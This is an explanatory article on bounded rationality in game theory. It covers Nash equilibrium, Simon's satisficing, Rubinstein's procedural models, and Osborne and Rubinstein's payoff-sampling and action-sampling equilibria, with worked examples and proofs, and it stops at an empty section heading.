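# Bounded rationality in game theory: sampling procedures, noisy choice and finite-state strategies

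## What does standard game theory assume about players, and what does bounded rationality change?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's outcome depends on other people's actions as well as her own. Examples include two firms competing on price and drivers choosing among the same few roads. The subject took shape with a 1944 book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern and with John Nash's work a few years later. Osborne and Rubinstein (1998), in *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, trace economists' interest in it to a weakness in the older theory of competitive markets, which assumes that each buyer and seller ignores what the others do.

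Standard game theory assumes very capable players who know what they want, understand the situation, and know how the others behave. Research on bounded rationality instead studies players whose knowledge, memory or ability to calculate is limited.

### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

In the simplest kind of game, a strategic game, each player has a set of actions and picks one without knowing what the others have picked. An outcome is a list of actions, one for each player, and each player ranks the outcomes from best to worst. Theorists usually represent this ranking with numbers called payoffs.

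The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in Osborne's *Nash Equilibrium* (2004), the police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay quiet, each spends one year in prison. If only one informs, she goes free and the other serves four years. If both inform, each serves three. Staying quiet means cooperating with the other suspect, and informing means defecting. Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) gives the game these payoffs, with player 1's listed first in each cell.

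| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Osborne writes the same game with the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The two versions are equivalent if the payoffs are ordinal, meaning that they give only the order in which a player ranks the outcomes. The game can also describe situations without prisoners. In another of Osborne's examples, two firms earn $1,000 each if both charge a high price and $600 each if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns $1,200 and its rival loses $200.

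A best reply is an action that does at least as well as any other, given what the other players do. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best reply both to a cooperator (a payoff of 4 instead of 3) and to a defector (1 instead of 0). Because defection does better whatever the opponent does, it strictly dominates cooperation. It would weakly dominate cooperation if it did better against some of the opponent's actions and tied against the rest. An action is dominated if another action dominates it, strictly or weakly.

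A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only her own action. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation gets 0 instead of 1. No other outcome is an equilibrium, because at least one player is cooperating and would gain by defecting. Both players would get 3 instead of 1 if both cooperated.

Some games have no equilibrium of this plain kind. Suppose two children each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. Whichever sides they show, the loser would rather have shown the other side. Theorists therefore allow mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over a player's actions. If each child shows heads with probability one half, neither can do better by changing. With mixed strategies, every game with finitely many players and actions has at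 least one equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, interpret the probabilities as shares of a large population. In the coin game, half the people in each role always show heads and the other half always show tails, so nobody has to randomise.

Ordinal payoffs are not enough when a player faces random opponents, because she has to compare gambles. For example, two friends want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. The Bach lover gets 2 if they meet at Bach, 1 if they meet at Stravinsky and 0 if they miss each other. She is indifferent between the concerts when her friend goes to Bach with probability 1/3, which is the probability her friend uses in the mixed equilibrium. If the 2 were a 9, she would rank the outcomes the same way, but the probability that makes her indifferent would be 1/10.

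Mixed strategies thus need payoffs that can be meaningfully averaged. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that such payoffs exist for any player whose preferences between gambles meet three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out. She must rank all gambles consistently. For any three gambles, some blend of the best and the worst must be as good to her as the middle one. And blending the same further gamble into two others, in the same proportion, must not change how she ranks them. Such a player behaves as if she maximised her average, or expected, payoff.

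In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is still the better choice when the opponent randomizes. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperation earns 3p on average and defection earns 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1. Defection earns exactly 1 more whatever p is, so no mixed strategy can be part of an equilibrium.

### What a Nash equilibrium requires of a player

Osborne and Rubinstein's 1998 paper lists what this way of analysing games takes for granted:

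- The player has well-defined preferences and picks the best action according to them.
- She understands the game, in the sense that she knows how the outcome depends on her own action and on everyone else's.
- She knows what the others do. She does not work it out from a theory of their behaviour; in equilibrium she simply has it right.

The last requirement seems the strangest, and theorists usually defend it by pointing to players' experience. Osborne imagines a large population for each role, with opponents drawn at random each time the game is played. A player who has played often enough knows how a typical opponent behaves, and she treats each game separately because she rarely meets the same person twice. Osborne concedes that many situations don't fit this description well.

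Correct expectations about other players matter more in some games than in others. They don't matter in the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is best whatever a player expects the other to do. Osborne points out that if people facing these payoffs do cooperate, wrong expectations cannot be the reason. Either they do not choose what is best for them, or they care about something that the payoffs leave out.

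In the traveller's dilemma, two people each name a number of dollars from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower number, and if the numbers differ, the person who named the higher one also pays $5 to the other. Someone who expects the other to name 300 should name 299 and collect $304. The same reasoning applies at every step down, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to name 180. Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook reports the answers of 21,000 game theory students around the world, of whom 22 per cent chose 180 and 43 per cent chose 300. The best choice against these answers was 298, so students who chose 180 did badly. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest that many people dislike taking a few dollars from a partner who is not trying to exploit them. That would reconcile the high answers with equilibrium by changing the payoffs. A simpler explanation is that most students did not follow the undercutting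 all the way down, or did not expect others to, and the data cannot distinguish between the two.

### Simon's proposal

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected to the "severe demands" that classical rationality makes. A person must foresee every possible outcome, value and rank them all, and attach probabilities wherever she lacks certainty. Simon knew of no evidence that people do these computations, or could, when a choice is at all complex. Game-theoretical models were his example of the "global rationality" he wanted to replace with a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power people actually have.

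Simon's main idea was that people look for an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. A man selling his house, for example, sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes an offer that reaches it. Simon also applied the idea to chess. He estimated that in two middle-game positions the next sixteen moves allowed about 10²⁴ legal sequences. A player who searched for a line that ended in a clearly won position, and then checked the opponent's replies along it, had to examine fewer than a hundred.

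Milton Friedman and others answered this criticism by arguing that a theory should be judged by its predictions, and that people need not reason like the theory's rational agent so long as they act as if they did. Rubinstein gives a condition under which people choose as if they were maximising. If a person who picks an item from a long list always picks it from any shorter list that still contains it, then some ranking accounts for all her choices, however she made them. Satisficing meets this condition if she always goes through the options in the same order, so an observer who sees only her choices cannot tell her from a maximiser.

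Other sensible shortcuts lead to choices that no single ranking can produce. Rubinstein describes a person who looks only at the first and last items in an alphabetical catalogue and takes the better one. If she likes b best, then a, then c, she picks b from the list a, b but picks a from the list a, b, c, even though b is still available. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) added that economists need not rely on indirect tests, because they can watch people decide, even second by second. He credited game theory with greatly clarifying concepts, but not with providing "satisfactory descriptions of actual human behavior".

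### Putting the process of choice into the model

People now use "bounded rationality" broadly, and Rubinstein complains that it is sometimes just an excuse for an incomplete or bad model. His own book deals with models in which "elements of the process of choice are embedded explicitly", so the modeller has to state how the player gets from her situation to her action. Using Simon's distinction, he gives up substantive rationality (behaviour that suits a person's goals) and keeps procedural rationality (behaviour that results from appropriate deliberation). He leaves out evolutionary models because their agents respond automatically, without deliberating.

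Procedural models differ from models that keep the rational player and add error. A modeller could assume, for instance, that players in the prisoner's dilemma defect 95 per cent of the time and cooperate by accident otherwise. That would allow for some cooperation, but the 5 per cent comes from outside the model, and the modeller learns nothing about why people slip or in which games they slip more. More careful versions make a player more likely to choose an action when its payoff is higher. Rubinstein presents one, after the psychologist Duncan Luce, and says that its appeal as a procedure remains to be shown. In a procedural model, the randomness comes from the way players decide. A player who tries each action once might meet a cooperator when she cooperates and a defector when she defects. She compares payoffs of 3 and 1 and reasonably concludes, from what she has seen, that cooperation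 is better.

Some evidence also counts against error as a general explanation. Rubinstein cites an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatens 600 lives. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and would otherwise save nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain, and under the other there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78 per cent chose the gamble. If people shared one preference and only made occasional mistakes, most people in both groups should choose the same programme. Rubinstein treats the reversal as a clue to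 how people choose and refuses to dismiss such behaviour as mistakes. He remarks that if many traders in a market believed that 1 + 1 = 3, their belief might matter for the economy.

The book grew out of lectures that Rubinstein gave over some eight years, and he presents it as a set of tools, with few conclusions about the economy. He admits that the field had achieved little by then, and says it is hard to name an economic work without full rationality whose results are as good as those of the standard models. He also worries that economists may assume full rationality more to discipline their modelling than because they believe people are fully rational, and that without this assumption an infinite number of plausible models can explain any social phenomenon. He does not resolve this worry.

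### Two ways to limit a player

For games, Rubinstein's programme leads to two families of models that relax different requirements. Random choice procedures drop the assumption that a player knows how the others behave. Osborne and Rubinstein's 1998 example is a newcomer to a town who has to find a route to work. She doesn't know which road is most congested, so she tries each one once and keeps the one that went best. She may reject the best road because she tried it on the day of a baseball game. Once she has settled on a route, she is part of the traffic that the next newcomer samples. In equilibrium, the proportion of newcomers who choose each road equals the proportion of existing drivers who use it. A player needs to know only which actions she has. In other procedures in this family, she observes a few of her opponents' past actions instead of trying each of her own.

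Finite-state strategies belong to repeated games, in which the same people play many times and see what happened before. A strategy in such a game must specify an action after every possible history, and some strategies require much more record-keeping than others. "Cooperate until the other defects, then defect for good" requires remembering only whether a defection has occurred. Theorists represent a strategy of this sort as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, and measure its complexity by the number of states. They may then cap that number or assume that players prefer fewer states. Rubinstein justifies this preference by arguing that complicated plans break down more easily, are harder to learn and may take longer to carry out. As Osborne and Rubinstein note, the players in these models still behave rationally, with complexity among the things they care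 about. They also still know their opponents' strategies, unlike a newcomer sampling roads.

### Simon's objections and Rubinstein's reply

Simon read a preliminary version of Rubinstein's book and found "much to disagree with". Rubinstein printed the criticism in the last chapter, with extracts from two letters. In the letter of 2 December 1996, Simon complained that the models came from the armchair. Apart from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, he found almost no evidence in the book, only remarks that something was common or a matter of casual observation. His training had taught him to ask how the writer knew such things. His own interest in the limits of reason began when he watched the city government of Milwaukee make its budgets.

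He also thought that Rubinstein had passed over decades of work in psychology and artificial intelligence, including computer programs that reproduce human problem-solving in considerable detail. He did not think more models of Rubinstein's kind would help: "At the moment we don't need more models; we need evidence". He wanted economists to look for a few mechanisms that account for what actually happens, and to leave aside phenomena they can only imagine.

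Rubinstein answered that he and Simon wanted different things from economic theory. A theorist may want to predict behaviour, advise people, sharpen economists' intuitions, or find connections between the concepts people use when they think about economic life. He placed Simon with those who predict and advise, and himself with those who look for connections. He compared this kind of theory to logic, whose models do not forecast how people use the word "true". He also cited Harold Hotelling's model of sellers on a main street, in which each seller moves to the centre to win more customers. Real sellers often set up elsewhere for other reasons, but the model still isolates one force and shows how it works.

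On this view, a procedure such as satisficing deserves study because it sounds like part of how people decide, whether or not anyone has shown that it is common. Rubinstein wrote that the simulation programs may imitate people well but are inconvenient for analytical work. Because there are so many ways to depart from full rationality, he did agree that the choice among them needs some basis in observation or experiment, but only enough to confirm the basic ingredients.

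In his second letter, of 7 February 1997, Simon rewrote Rubinstein's list of open questions. Rubinstein had asked how different reasoning procedures relate to one another, and Simon asked instead which procedures people actually use, and why.

Rubinstein's defence is sound for a model that only traces the logic of an idea, as Hotelling's does. It is weaker as a way to choose between models, because by his own account the plausible alternatives are endless, and two theorists can easily disagree about which sounds natural. Many of these models also give definite numbers, such as how often players will take each action in a particular game. Anyone can compare those numbers with what people do, even if the theorist did not intend them as predictions.

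## What happens when each player tries every action once and keeps the best?

Osborne and Rubinstein describe a newcomer to a town who tries each road once and then keeps using the one that went best. Their 1998 paper turns this habit into a model that predicts how often people take each action in a game. In bargaining, for example, someone who was tough once and won, and soft once and lost, will be tough from then on. Someone with the opposite luck will be soft, and both affect the experience of whoever bargains with them next.

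### The model

In a symmetric two-player game, both players have the same actions and the same payoff function u, where u(a, b) is a player's payoff when she plays a and her opponent plays b. In a large population, a fraction α(x) of people play each action x. A newcomer tries every action once, each time against a new opponent drawn at random, so action a gives her u(a, b) with probability α(b). She keeps the action with the highest payoff, breaking ties at random. The probability that she keeps a is w(a, α), and Osborne and Rubinstein call the action she keeps the "winner".

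An S(1) equilibrium is a distribution α for which w(a, α) = α(a) for every action a, where w(a, α) is the probability that a newcomer chooses a after trying each action once (the 1 in S(1)) against the population. The newcomers' choices therefore leave the distribution of actions unchanged. In games with more players or different roles, each player samples against the behaviour of all the others, and the condition must hold for every role.

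Rubinstein illustrates the choice rule with two gambles. Gamble a pays $0 or $2 with equal probability, and gamble b pays $1 or $3 with equal probability. A person who tries each once chooses a only if a paid $2 and b paid $1. She therefore chooses a with probability 1/4, even though b pays a dollar more on average. In a game, the probability of choosing each action also depends on what everybody chooses.

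Every game with finitely many actions has an S(1) equilibrium. The population shares of the k actions are a list of k non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The winning probabilities are another such list, because the newcomer always ends up with exactly one action. They are sums of products of the population shares, so they vary continuously with those shares. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that any continuous rule that takes such a list and returns one of the same kind leaves at least one list unchanged, and that list is an S(1) equilibrium.

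### A worked example

In this game, the table gives the payoffs of the player who chooses the row.

| | Opponent plays a | Opponent plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **She plays a** | 2 | 4 |
| **She plays b** | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the share of the population that plays a. The newcomer's two trials can turn out in four ways.

| Opponent when she tries a | Opponent when she tries b | Payoff from a | Payoff from b | She keeps | Probability |
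|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 2 | 3 | b | p² |
| a | b | 2 | 1 | a | p(1 − p) |
| b | a | 4 | 3 | a | p(1 − p) |
| b | b | 4 | 1 | a | (1 − p)² |

She keeps b only in the first case, so she keeps a with probability 1 − p². In equilibrium this probability equals p, which gives p² + p − 1 = 0. The positive solution is p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62.

In the mixed Nash equilibrium, the average payoff of a, 2p + 4(1 − p), equals that of b, 3p + (1 − p), so p, the share of people playing a, is 0.75. At the S(1) value of 0.62, a earns about 2.76 on average and b about 2.24. Anyone who knew these shares would play a, but 38 per cent of people play b because it paid more when they tried each action once.

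Some games have many S(1) equilibria. If action a yields 4 against a and 1 against b, while b yields 3 against a and 2 against b, a player who tries each action once chooses a exactly when the trial of a was against an opponent who played a. When each opponent plays a with probability p, this also happens with probability p, so every distribution is an equilibrium. The game has only three symmetric Nash equilibria, at p = 0, 1/2 and 1.

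Everybody playing the same action is an S(1) equilibrium exactly when that action is a strictly better reply to itself than any other action. A newcomer to such a population meets the same behaviour in every trial, so she learns each action's exact payoff against it. If another action gave the same payoff, some newcomers would choose it.

### What the player compares

A player who tries each action once doesn't average payoffs, so only the order of the payoffs matters. If the 4 in the worked example became 400, she would make the same choice in all four cases and the equilibrium would stay at 0.62. The mixed Nash equilibrium would move from 0.75 to above 0.99.

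However, a sampler compares her payoff from a against one opponent with her payoff from b against another, who may have played a different action. A player who knows her opponent's action never needs to make that comparison. Suppose that every player gets a bonus of 10 whenever her opponent plays b. Her own action does not affect the bonus, so the Nash equilibria do not change. But the sampler credits the bonus to the action she was trying. Action a now gives her 2 against a and 14 against b, while action b gives her 3 against a and 11 against b. Action a does better exactly when she tried it against an opponent who played b, so p = 1 − p and the equilibrium moves from 0.62 to 0.5.

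A player who tries every action once and keeps the best can end up cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma because her trials are independent. Similarly, when a newcomer drives on the highway one day and through the centre the next, the traffic may differ between the two days. In Nash equilibrium, a player has one belief about her opponent and uses it to work out the payoff from each of her actions. A sampler links each action to a payoff separately. If she gets 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, her opponents must have acted differently in the two trials, but she can't notice this unless she knows how her payoff depends on what the opponent does.

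### Real and imagined trials

Osborne and Rubinstein give the model two interpretations. In the first, the trials really happen, as they do for the newcomer to the town. In the second, which they call virtual experimentation, the player links actions to consequences in her mind. She may draw on similar games she has played, on what she has seen others do or on what she learned in school. The results are random, but the probability of her linking a payoff to an action must equal the probability that the action really yields it. Osborne and Rubinstein compare this requirement to the assumption in Nash equilibrium that players hold correct beliefs about their opponents. Rubinstein prefers the second interpretation.

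The first interpretation is easier to defend, because real trials automatically produce the right frequencies. In the second, it is unclear how a player who knows neither the payoffs nor her opponents' behaviour could imagine outcomes in the right proportions. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025), in *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game*, give one answer in a model of people who can hunt together or alone. For each action, the player tosses an imaginary coin once, which lands heads with the probability she assigns to the other person cooperating. This makes the mental process precise, but the player needs knowledge of the payoffs and a belief about her opponent, and Osborne and Rubinstein designed the procedure for people who may have neither.

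People can also learn from others' experience. In Szech (2011), *Becoming a bad doctor*, each patient asks one former client of each doctor whether the treatment worked. She believes that a doctor who cured this client will cure her too, and goes to the cheapest of the doctors with a good report. Osborne and Rubinstein note that learning from others works only if someone has tried each action. Danenberg and Spiegler (2023), in *Representative Sampling Equilibrium*, add that people who rely on friends or online reviews hear more about popular hotels than unpopular ones. Trying each option equally often therefore describes deliberate experiments better than casual observation.

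### When players choose dominated actions

When players try each action once in the prisoner's dilemma, everyone defects in equilibrium, even though a player can find cooperation better than defection in her sample. *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2020) gives a short proof, due to Sethi. Let q be the share of cooperators. Cooperation does better only if the player meets a cooperator when she cooperates and a defector when she defects, which has probability q(1 − q). In equilibrium this probability must equal q, which happens only when q is zero.

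The same holds in every game with two players and two actions if one action strictly dominates the other. Suppose that a strictly dominates b. If both trials meet the same opponent's action, a pays more. So b can match or beat a only if the trials meet different actions, which can happen in two ways:

- b's trial meets a and a's trial meets b, and u(b, a) ≥ u(a, b).
- b's trial meets b and a's trial meets a, and u(b, b) ≥ u(a, a).

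The inequalities u(b, a) ≥ u(a, b) and u(b, b) ≥ u(a, a) cannot both hold, because together with dominance they would give u(a, a) > u(b, a) ≥ u(a, b) > u(b, b) ≥ u(a, a). So b can win in at most one of the two cases, and each case has probability α(a)α(b). If some people played b, this would be less than α(b). But in equilibrium b must win with probability α(b), so nobody plays b.

When each player has three actions, players can still choose strictly dominated ones. In Osborne and Rubinstein's example, two people each own two books. Each values her own books at 1 apiece and the other's at 3 apiece, and decides how many to give away with no promise of getting anything back.

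| | Partner gives 0 | Partner gives 1 | Partner gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She gives 0** | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| **She gives 1** | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| **She gives 2** | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Each book a player gives away lowers her payoff by 1, whatever her partner does. Giving nothing therefore strictly dominates both gifts, and nobody gives anything in the only Nash equilibrium. That is also an S(1) equilibrium. In another, people give no books with probability of about 0.52, one with probability 0.28 and two with probability 0.20. Sethi (2000) reports in *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players* that these are the only two S(1) equilibria.

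A newcomer ends up preferring to give both books in two cases. In the first, she gives both and receives both of her partner's books, for a payoff of 6, while neither of her other two partners gave two books. This has probability 0.20 × 0.80², or about 0.128. In the second, she gives both and receives one, for a payoff of 3, while her other two partners gave nothing. This has probability 0.28 × 0.52², or about 0.076. The sum is about 0.20, the share of people who give two books. The same calculation gives 0.52 for giving nothing and 0.28 for giving one book.

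In this equilibrium, people give away 0.68 books on average, and the average payoff is about 3.4, compared with 2 when nobody gives. Each giver would still do better by always keeping her books, for an average payoff of about 4.

Dominated actions can also survive in games with only two actions if there are more than two players. In Sethi's three-player example, the dominant action gives a payoff of 1, 3 or 5 when none, one or both of the other players choose the dominated one. The dominated action gives 1 less in each case. In one S(1) equilibrium everyone chooses the dominant action, and in the other about 28 per cent choose the dominated one. Two opponents can behave in three different combinations, so there are more ways for a player to try the dominated action against a more favourable combination than the dominant one.

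### A dominated action is never the more common one

If action a dominates action b, even weakly, then players choose a at least as often as b in every S(1) equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this by pairing up the possible results of a newcomer's trials.

1. Take any set of trials in which b wins or ties for first place.
2. Swap the opponents that she met when she tried a and when she tried b, and leave the other trials alone. The new set of trials is exactly as likely as the old one, because she draws all her opponents independently from the same population.
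3. Action a now faces the opponent that b faced, and dominance means that it earns at least as much as b did. Action b faces a's old opponent and earns no more than a did. The other actions earn what they earned before.
4. So a now wins or ties for first place, with no more actions sharing the tie than before.

The swap turns different sets of trials into different sets, so each set in which b can win is matched with its own set in which a has at least as good a chance of winning. Therefore w(a, α) ≥ w(b, α) whatever the population does. In equilibrium, these probabilities are the shares of people who play a and b.

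The theorem does not imply that everyone plays a weakly dominant action. Suppose a pays 2 against a and 1 against b, while b pays 2 against a and 0 against b. If everyone played a, both actions would pay 2, and half the newcomers would choose b. In the only S(1) equilibrium, a share of about 0.59 plays a. If the tie instead occurs against b, and a is better against a, everyone plays a in equilibrium.

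*Stable Sampling Equilibrium in Common Pool Resource Games* (Cárdenas, Mantilla and Sethi, 2015) compares predictions of this kind with the results of an experiment on 230 students. In groups of five, the students chose how much to take from a shared resource, from 1 to 8 units, in each of ten rounds. A student always earned more by taking more, but each unit taken lowered everyone else's payoff. Each would earn 320 if all took 8 and 757.5 if all took 1. Everyone taking 8 is the only Nash equilibrium and is also an S(1) equilibrium. The paper uses a stability test to select a second S(1) equilibrium.

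| Units taken | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(1) prediction (%) | 1.5 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 11.7 | 14.6 | 18.5 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
| Students' choices (%) | 5.9 | 7.1 | 10.4 | 13.1 | 14.1 | 15.8 | 14.7 | 18.9 |

Students made strictly dominated choices about four times out of five. Each amount dominates every smaller one, so the theorem implies that the percentages should never fall from left to right. The students' choices fit this except between 6 and 7 units. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the students had payoff tables and played in groups over several rounds, unlike the model's newcomers. A model in which people make more mistakes when mistakes lose them less also predicts a rising pattern. It fits these data more closely once the researchers choose its error rate to suit them, whereas the S(1) prediction has no number to adjust.

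Unselfishness could also explain why the students held back. *Efficiency and stability of sampling equilibrium in public goods games* (Mantilla, Sethi and Cárdenas, 2020) studies games in which people contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. If the return is high enough, contributing everything is best for both the individual and the group, yet some people still held back in the few experiments with such payoffs. Unselfishness does not easily explain this. Sampling can, at least in groups of three or more, because a player may happen to try holding back when others are generous, and so get a higher payoff from it.

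### Games in which sampling agrees with Nash equilibrium

Sometimes even one trial per action is enough to rule an action out. An action b disappears from every S(1) equilibrium under two conditions:

- Some action a always pays more than b pays, except possibly when b meets an opponent who also plays b.
- Some action c pays at least as much as b against an opponent who plays b.

By the first condition, the newcomer can choose b only if she met a b player when she tried it, which has probability α(b). By the second, b is not always her only best action even then, because she may also have met a b player when she tried c. So if anyone plays b, the newcomer chooses it with probability less than α(b).

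In a simple model of price competition named after the economist Joseph Bertrand, this procedure leads everyone to charge the lowest price, as in the Nash equilibrium. Two sellers with no costs choose from a list of prices. Buyers go to the cheaper seller, and equal prices split the market. The highest price earns money only if the rival charges it too, while the lowest price always earns something. If the steps between prices are small, slightly undercutting a rival who charges the highest price is better than matching her, so nobody charges the highest price. The same argument then rules out the next highest price, and so on until only the lowest is left.

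Hotelling's model of sellers on a main street gives the same result. Suppose five customers stand at positions 1 to 5 and each goes to the nearer seller. A seller at one end serves at most half the customers, and only when her rival is also at an end. A seller in the middle always serves at least half, and exactly half only when her rival is there too. An end position can therefore tie with the middle but never beat it, and it ties too rarely to be chosen in equilibrium. Once nobody stands at the ends, the same reasoning rules out positions 2 and 4. Both sellers stand in the middle in the only S(1) equilibrium, which is also the only Nash equilibrium.

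A third example has several Nash equilibria but only one S(1) equilibrium. A seller owns something that is worth 4 to a buyer and 0 to herself. She names a price of 1, 2 or 3, and the buyer names the most he will pay, also 1, 2 or 3. They trade at the seller's price if the buyer's limit is at least that high. Any choice of the same number by both players is a Nash equilibrium. If both name 1, for instance, the seller would lose the sale by asking for more, and the buyer cannot get a better price.

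In the only S(1) equilibrium, every seller asks for 3 and every buyer sets a limit of 3. Suppose instead that some sellers ask for 1. A limit of 1 can do best for a buyer only if its trial met such a seller, and it merely ties if her trial of 2 or 3 met one too. So the share of buyers who set a limit of 1 is smaller than the share of sellers who ask for 1. A seller always earns 1 from a price of 1, and earns 2 from a price of 2 unless the buyer's limit is 1. So a price of 1 can do best only if the trial of 2 met a buyer with a limit of 1, and the share of sellers who ask for 1 cannot exceed the share of such buyers. This is a contradiction, so no seller asks for 1. A limit of 1 then never leads to a trade, while a limit of 3 always does, so no buyer sets a limit of 1 either. The same argument rules out 2. Buyers drift towards high limits because a high limit never loses them a trade, and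 sellers learn that high prices work.

### Listing the same action twice

The predictions depend on how the modeller lists the actions. Osborne and Rubinstein show this with a game in which the first action pays 4 against an opponent who plays the last action and 1 otherwise, while the last action pays 2 against itself and 3 otherwise. If the first action is listed K times under different names, a player keeps the last action only when none of the K copies met an opponent who plays it. The equilibrium probability p of the last action therefore satisfies p = (1 − p)^K.

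With one copy, p is 1/2, as in the symmetric Nash equilibrium. It falls to about 0.38 with two copies and about 0.16 with ten, and approaches zero as K grows. In Nash equilibrium, the probability stays at 1/2 however many copies there are, because a player who knows how the population behaves gains nothing from an extra copy of an action.

Under the first interpretation, this is a reasonable prediction about people who do not realise that two options are the same. A driver who counts two lanes of one highway as separate routes tries that highway twice and has two chances of a good day on it. The effect is a more serious problem for anyone predicting behaviour, because the game does not determine how finely people divide up their options. For example, the modeller may choose whether a shop has three possible prices or thirty, and in some games that choice changes the prediction.

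## What changes when players take more samples, or sample their opponents instead?

A newcomer to a town could drive each road five times instead of once and compare the total travel times. Or she could ask a few commuters which road they take and work out the best reply. Each procedure has its own equilibrium, and which one players use matters more than how many samples they take.

### Several trials of each action

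In an S(K) equilibrium, each player tries every action K times, each time against a new opponent, and keeps the action with the highest total payoff. As in an S(1) equilibrium, these choices leave the share of the population playing each action unchanged. Osborne and Rubinstein note that an S(K) equilibrium exists for every K, and that a dominated action is still never more common than the one that dominates it.

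When a player tries each action more than once, the order of the payoffs is no longer enough to determine her choice. In one game, action a yields 2 against a and 4 against b, while b yields 3 against a and 1 against b. A newcomer who tries each action twice might meet one opponent of each kind when she plays a and two opponents playing a when she plays b, for a total of 6 from each action. If the 4 were a 5, she would choose a, and if it were 3.5, she would choose b, although the four payoffs are in the same order each time. The payoffs therefore have to measure how much better one outcome is than another, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's do.

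In this game, the equilibrium share of a rises from 0.62 with one trial to 0.64 with two. As K grows, it approaches 0.75, the share in the mixed Nash equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein prove more generally that if the S(K) equilibria approach some distribution as K grows, that distribution is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the limit were not a Nash equilibrium. Then some people would still play an action a in the limit even though another action, b, had a higher average payoff. With enough trials, sample averages are almost certain to be close to the true averages, so a would almost never beat b. But the share of people who play a equals the probability that a wins, so that share would shrink to zero, a contradiction.

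The converse is false, because some Nash equilibria are not the limit of any S(K) equilibria. The table below gives the row player's payoffs in an example.

| | Opponent plays T | Opponent plays M | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She plays T** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **She plays M** | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **She plays B** | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Whenever M and B are equally common, all three actions have an average payoff of 1, so every such distribution is a Nash equilibrium, including the one where everyone plays T. In an S(K) equilibrium M and B must also be equally common, because if more people played M, newcomers would find B better more often than M.

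The total from T is always K. The total from M is as likely to be above K as below it, and a tie becomes unlikely as K grows. The same is true of B, whose trials are independent of M's. T therefore has the highest total only if both of the others fall below K, which has a probability close to 1/4 when K is large. As K grows, the equilibrium shares approach 1/4 for T and 3/8 each for M and B. Even with a single trial, T's share is about 0.255. When several actions have the same average payoff, Nash equilibrium doesn't determine how many people choose each one, but with sampling the shares depend on how often each action comes out ahead by luck.

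### More trials can leave everyone worse off

Osborne and Rubinstein give a game in which more careful players earn less.

| | Opponent plays top | Opponent plays bottom |
|---|---|---|
| **She plays top** | 0 | 2 |
| **She plays bottom** | 0 | 1 |

Top weakly dominates bottom. Let p be the share of people who play top. A player who tries each action once chooses top if the trial of top is against someone playing bottom, which has probability 1 − p. If both trials are against people playing top, both actions earn 0 and the player chooses top half the time. So p = (1 − p) + p²/2, which gives p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. When their opponent plays bottom, people earn 2 from top and 1 from bottom. Otherwise they earn 0, so the average payoff is (1 − p)(2p + 1 − p) = 1 − p², or about 0.66.

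With two trials, p rises to about 0.64 and the average payoff falls to about 0.59. As the number of trials K grows, p approaches 1 and the payoff approaches 0. A person who took more trials while everybody else took one would gain, because she would choose top more often. But when everybody takes more trials, fewer bottom players are left to profit from.

### Observing what other people do

A player who knows the rules of the game can sample other people's actions instead of testing her own. In Osborne and Rubinstein's *Sampling Equilibrium, with an Application to Strategic Voting* (2003), each player observes the actions of k other people, assumes that the whole population behaves like this sample, and responds optimally. A sampling equilibrium is a distribution of actions that these responses reproduce. Researchers often call the procedure action sampling, to distinguish it from the payoff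 sampling of the 1998 paper. If a sample makes several actions equally good, they usually assume that the player picks each with equal probability.

In the game above, a player who observes one opponent plays b after seeing a, and a after seeing b, so the equilibrium share of a is 1/2. With two observations, she plays b only if both opponents played a, so the share p satisfies p = 1 − p², which gives 0.62. The share is 0.68 with three observations but 0.64 with four, because a sample of three a's and one b leaves her indifferent. The share approaches 0.75 as the sample grows, but it does not rise with every added observation.

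According to *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021), action sampling fits people who know the payoffs but not how the population behaves, while payoff sampling fits people who don't know the payoffs or who get no feedback about what their opponents did. An action sampler needs to know her own payoff from every combination of actions and to see other people's choices, while a payoff sampler needs only a record of her actions and the payoff she received each time.

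As a result, an action sampler never plays a strictly dominated action, since it is not the best reply to any sample. She always defects in the prisoner's dilemma and gives away no books in the exchange of books. Adding a bonus that depends only on her opponent's action does not change her choice. The generosity in the previous section's book exchange requires that people not know the payoff table, or not use it.

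### How many supporters does a centrist need?

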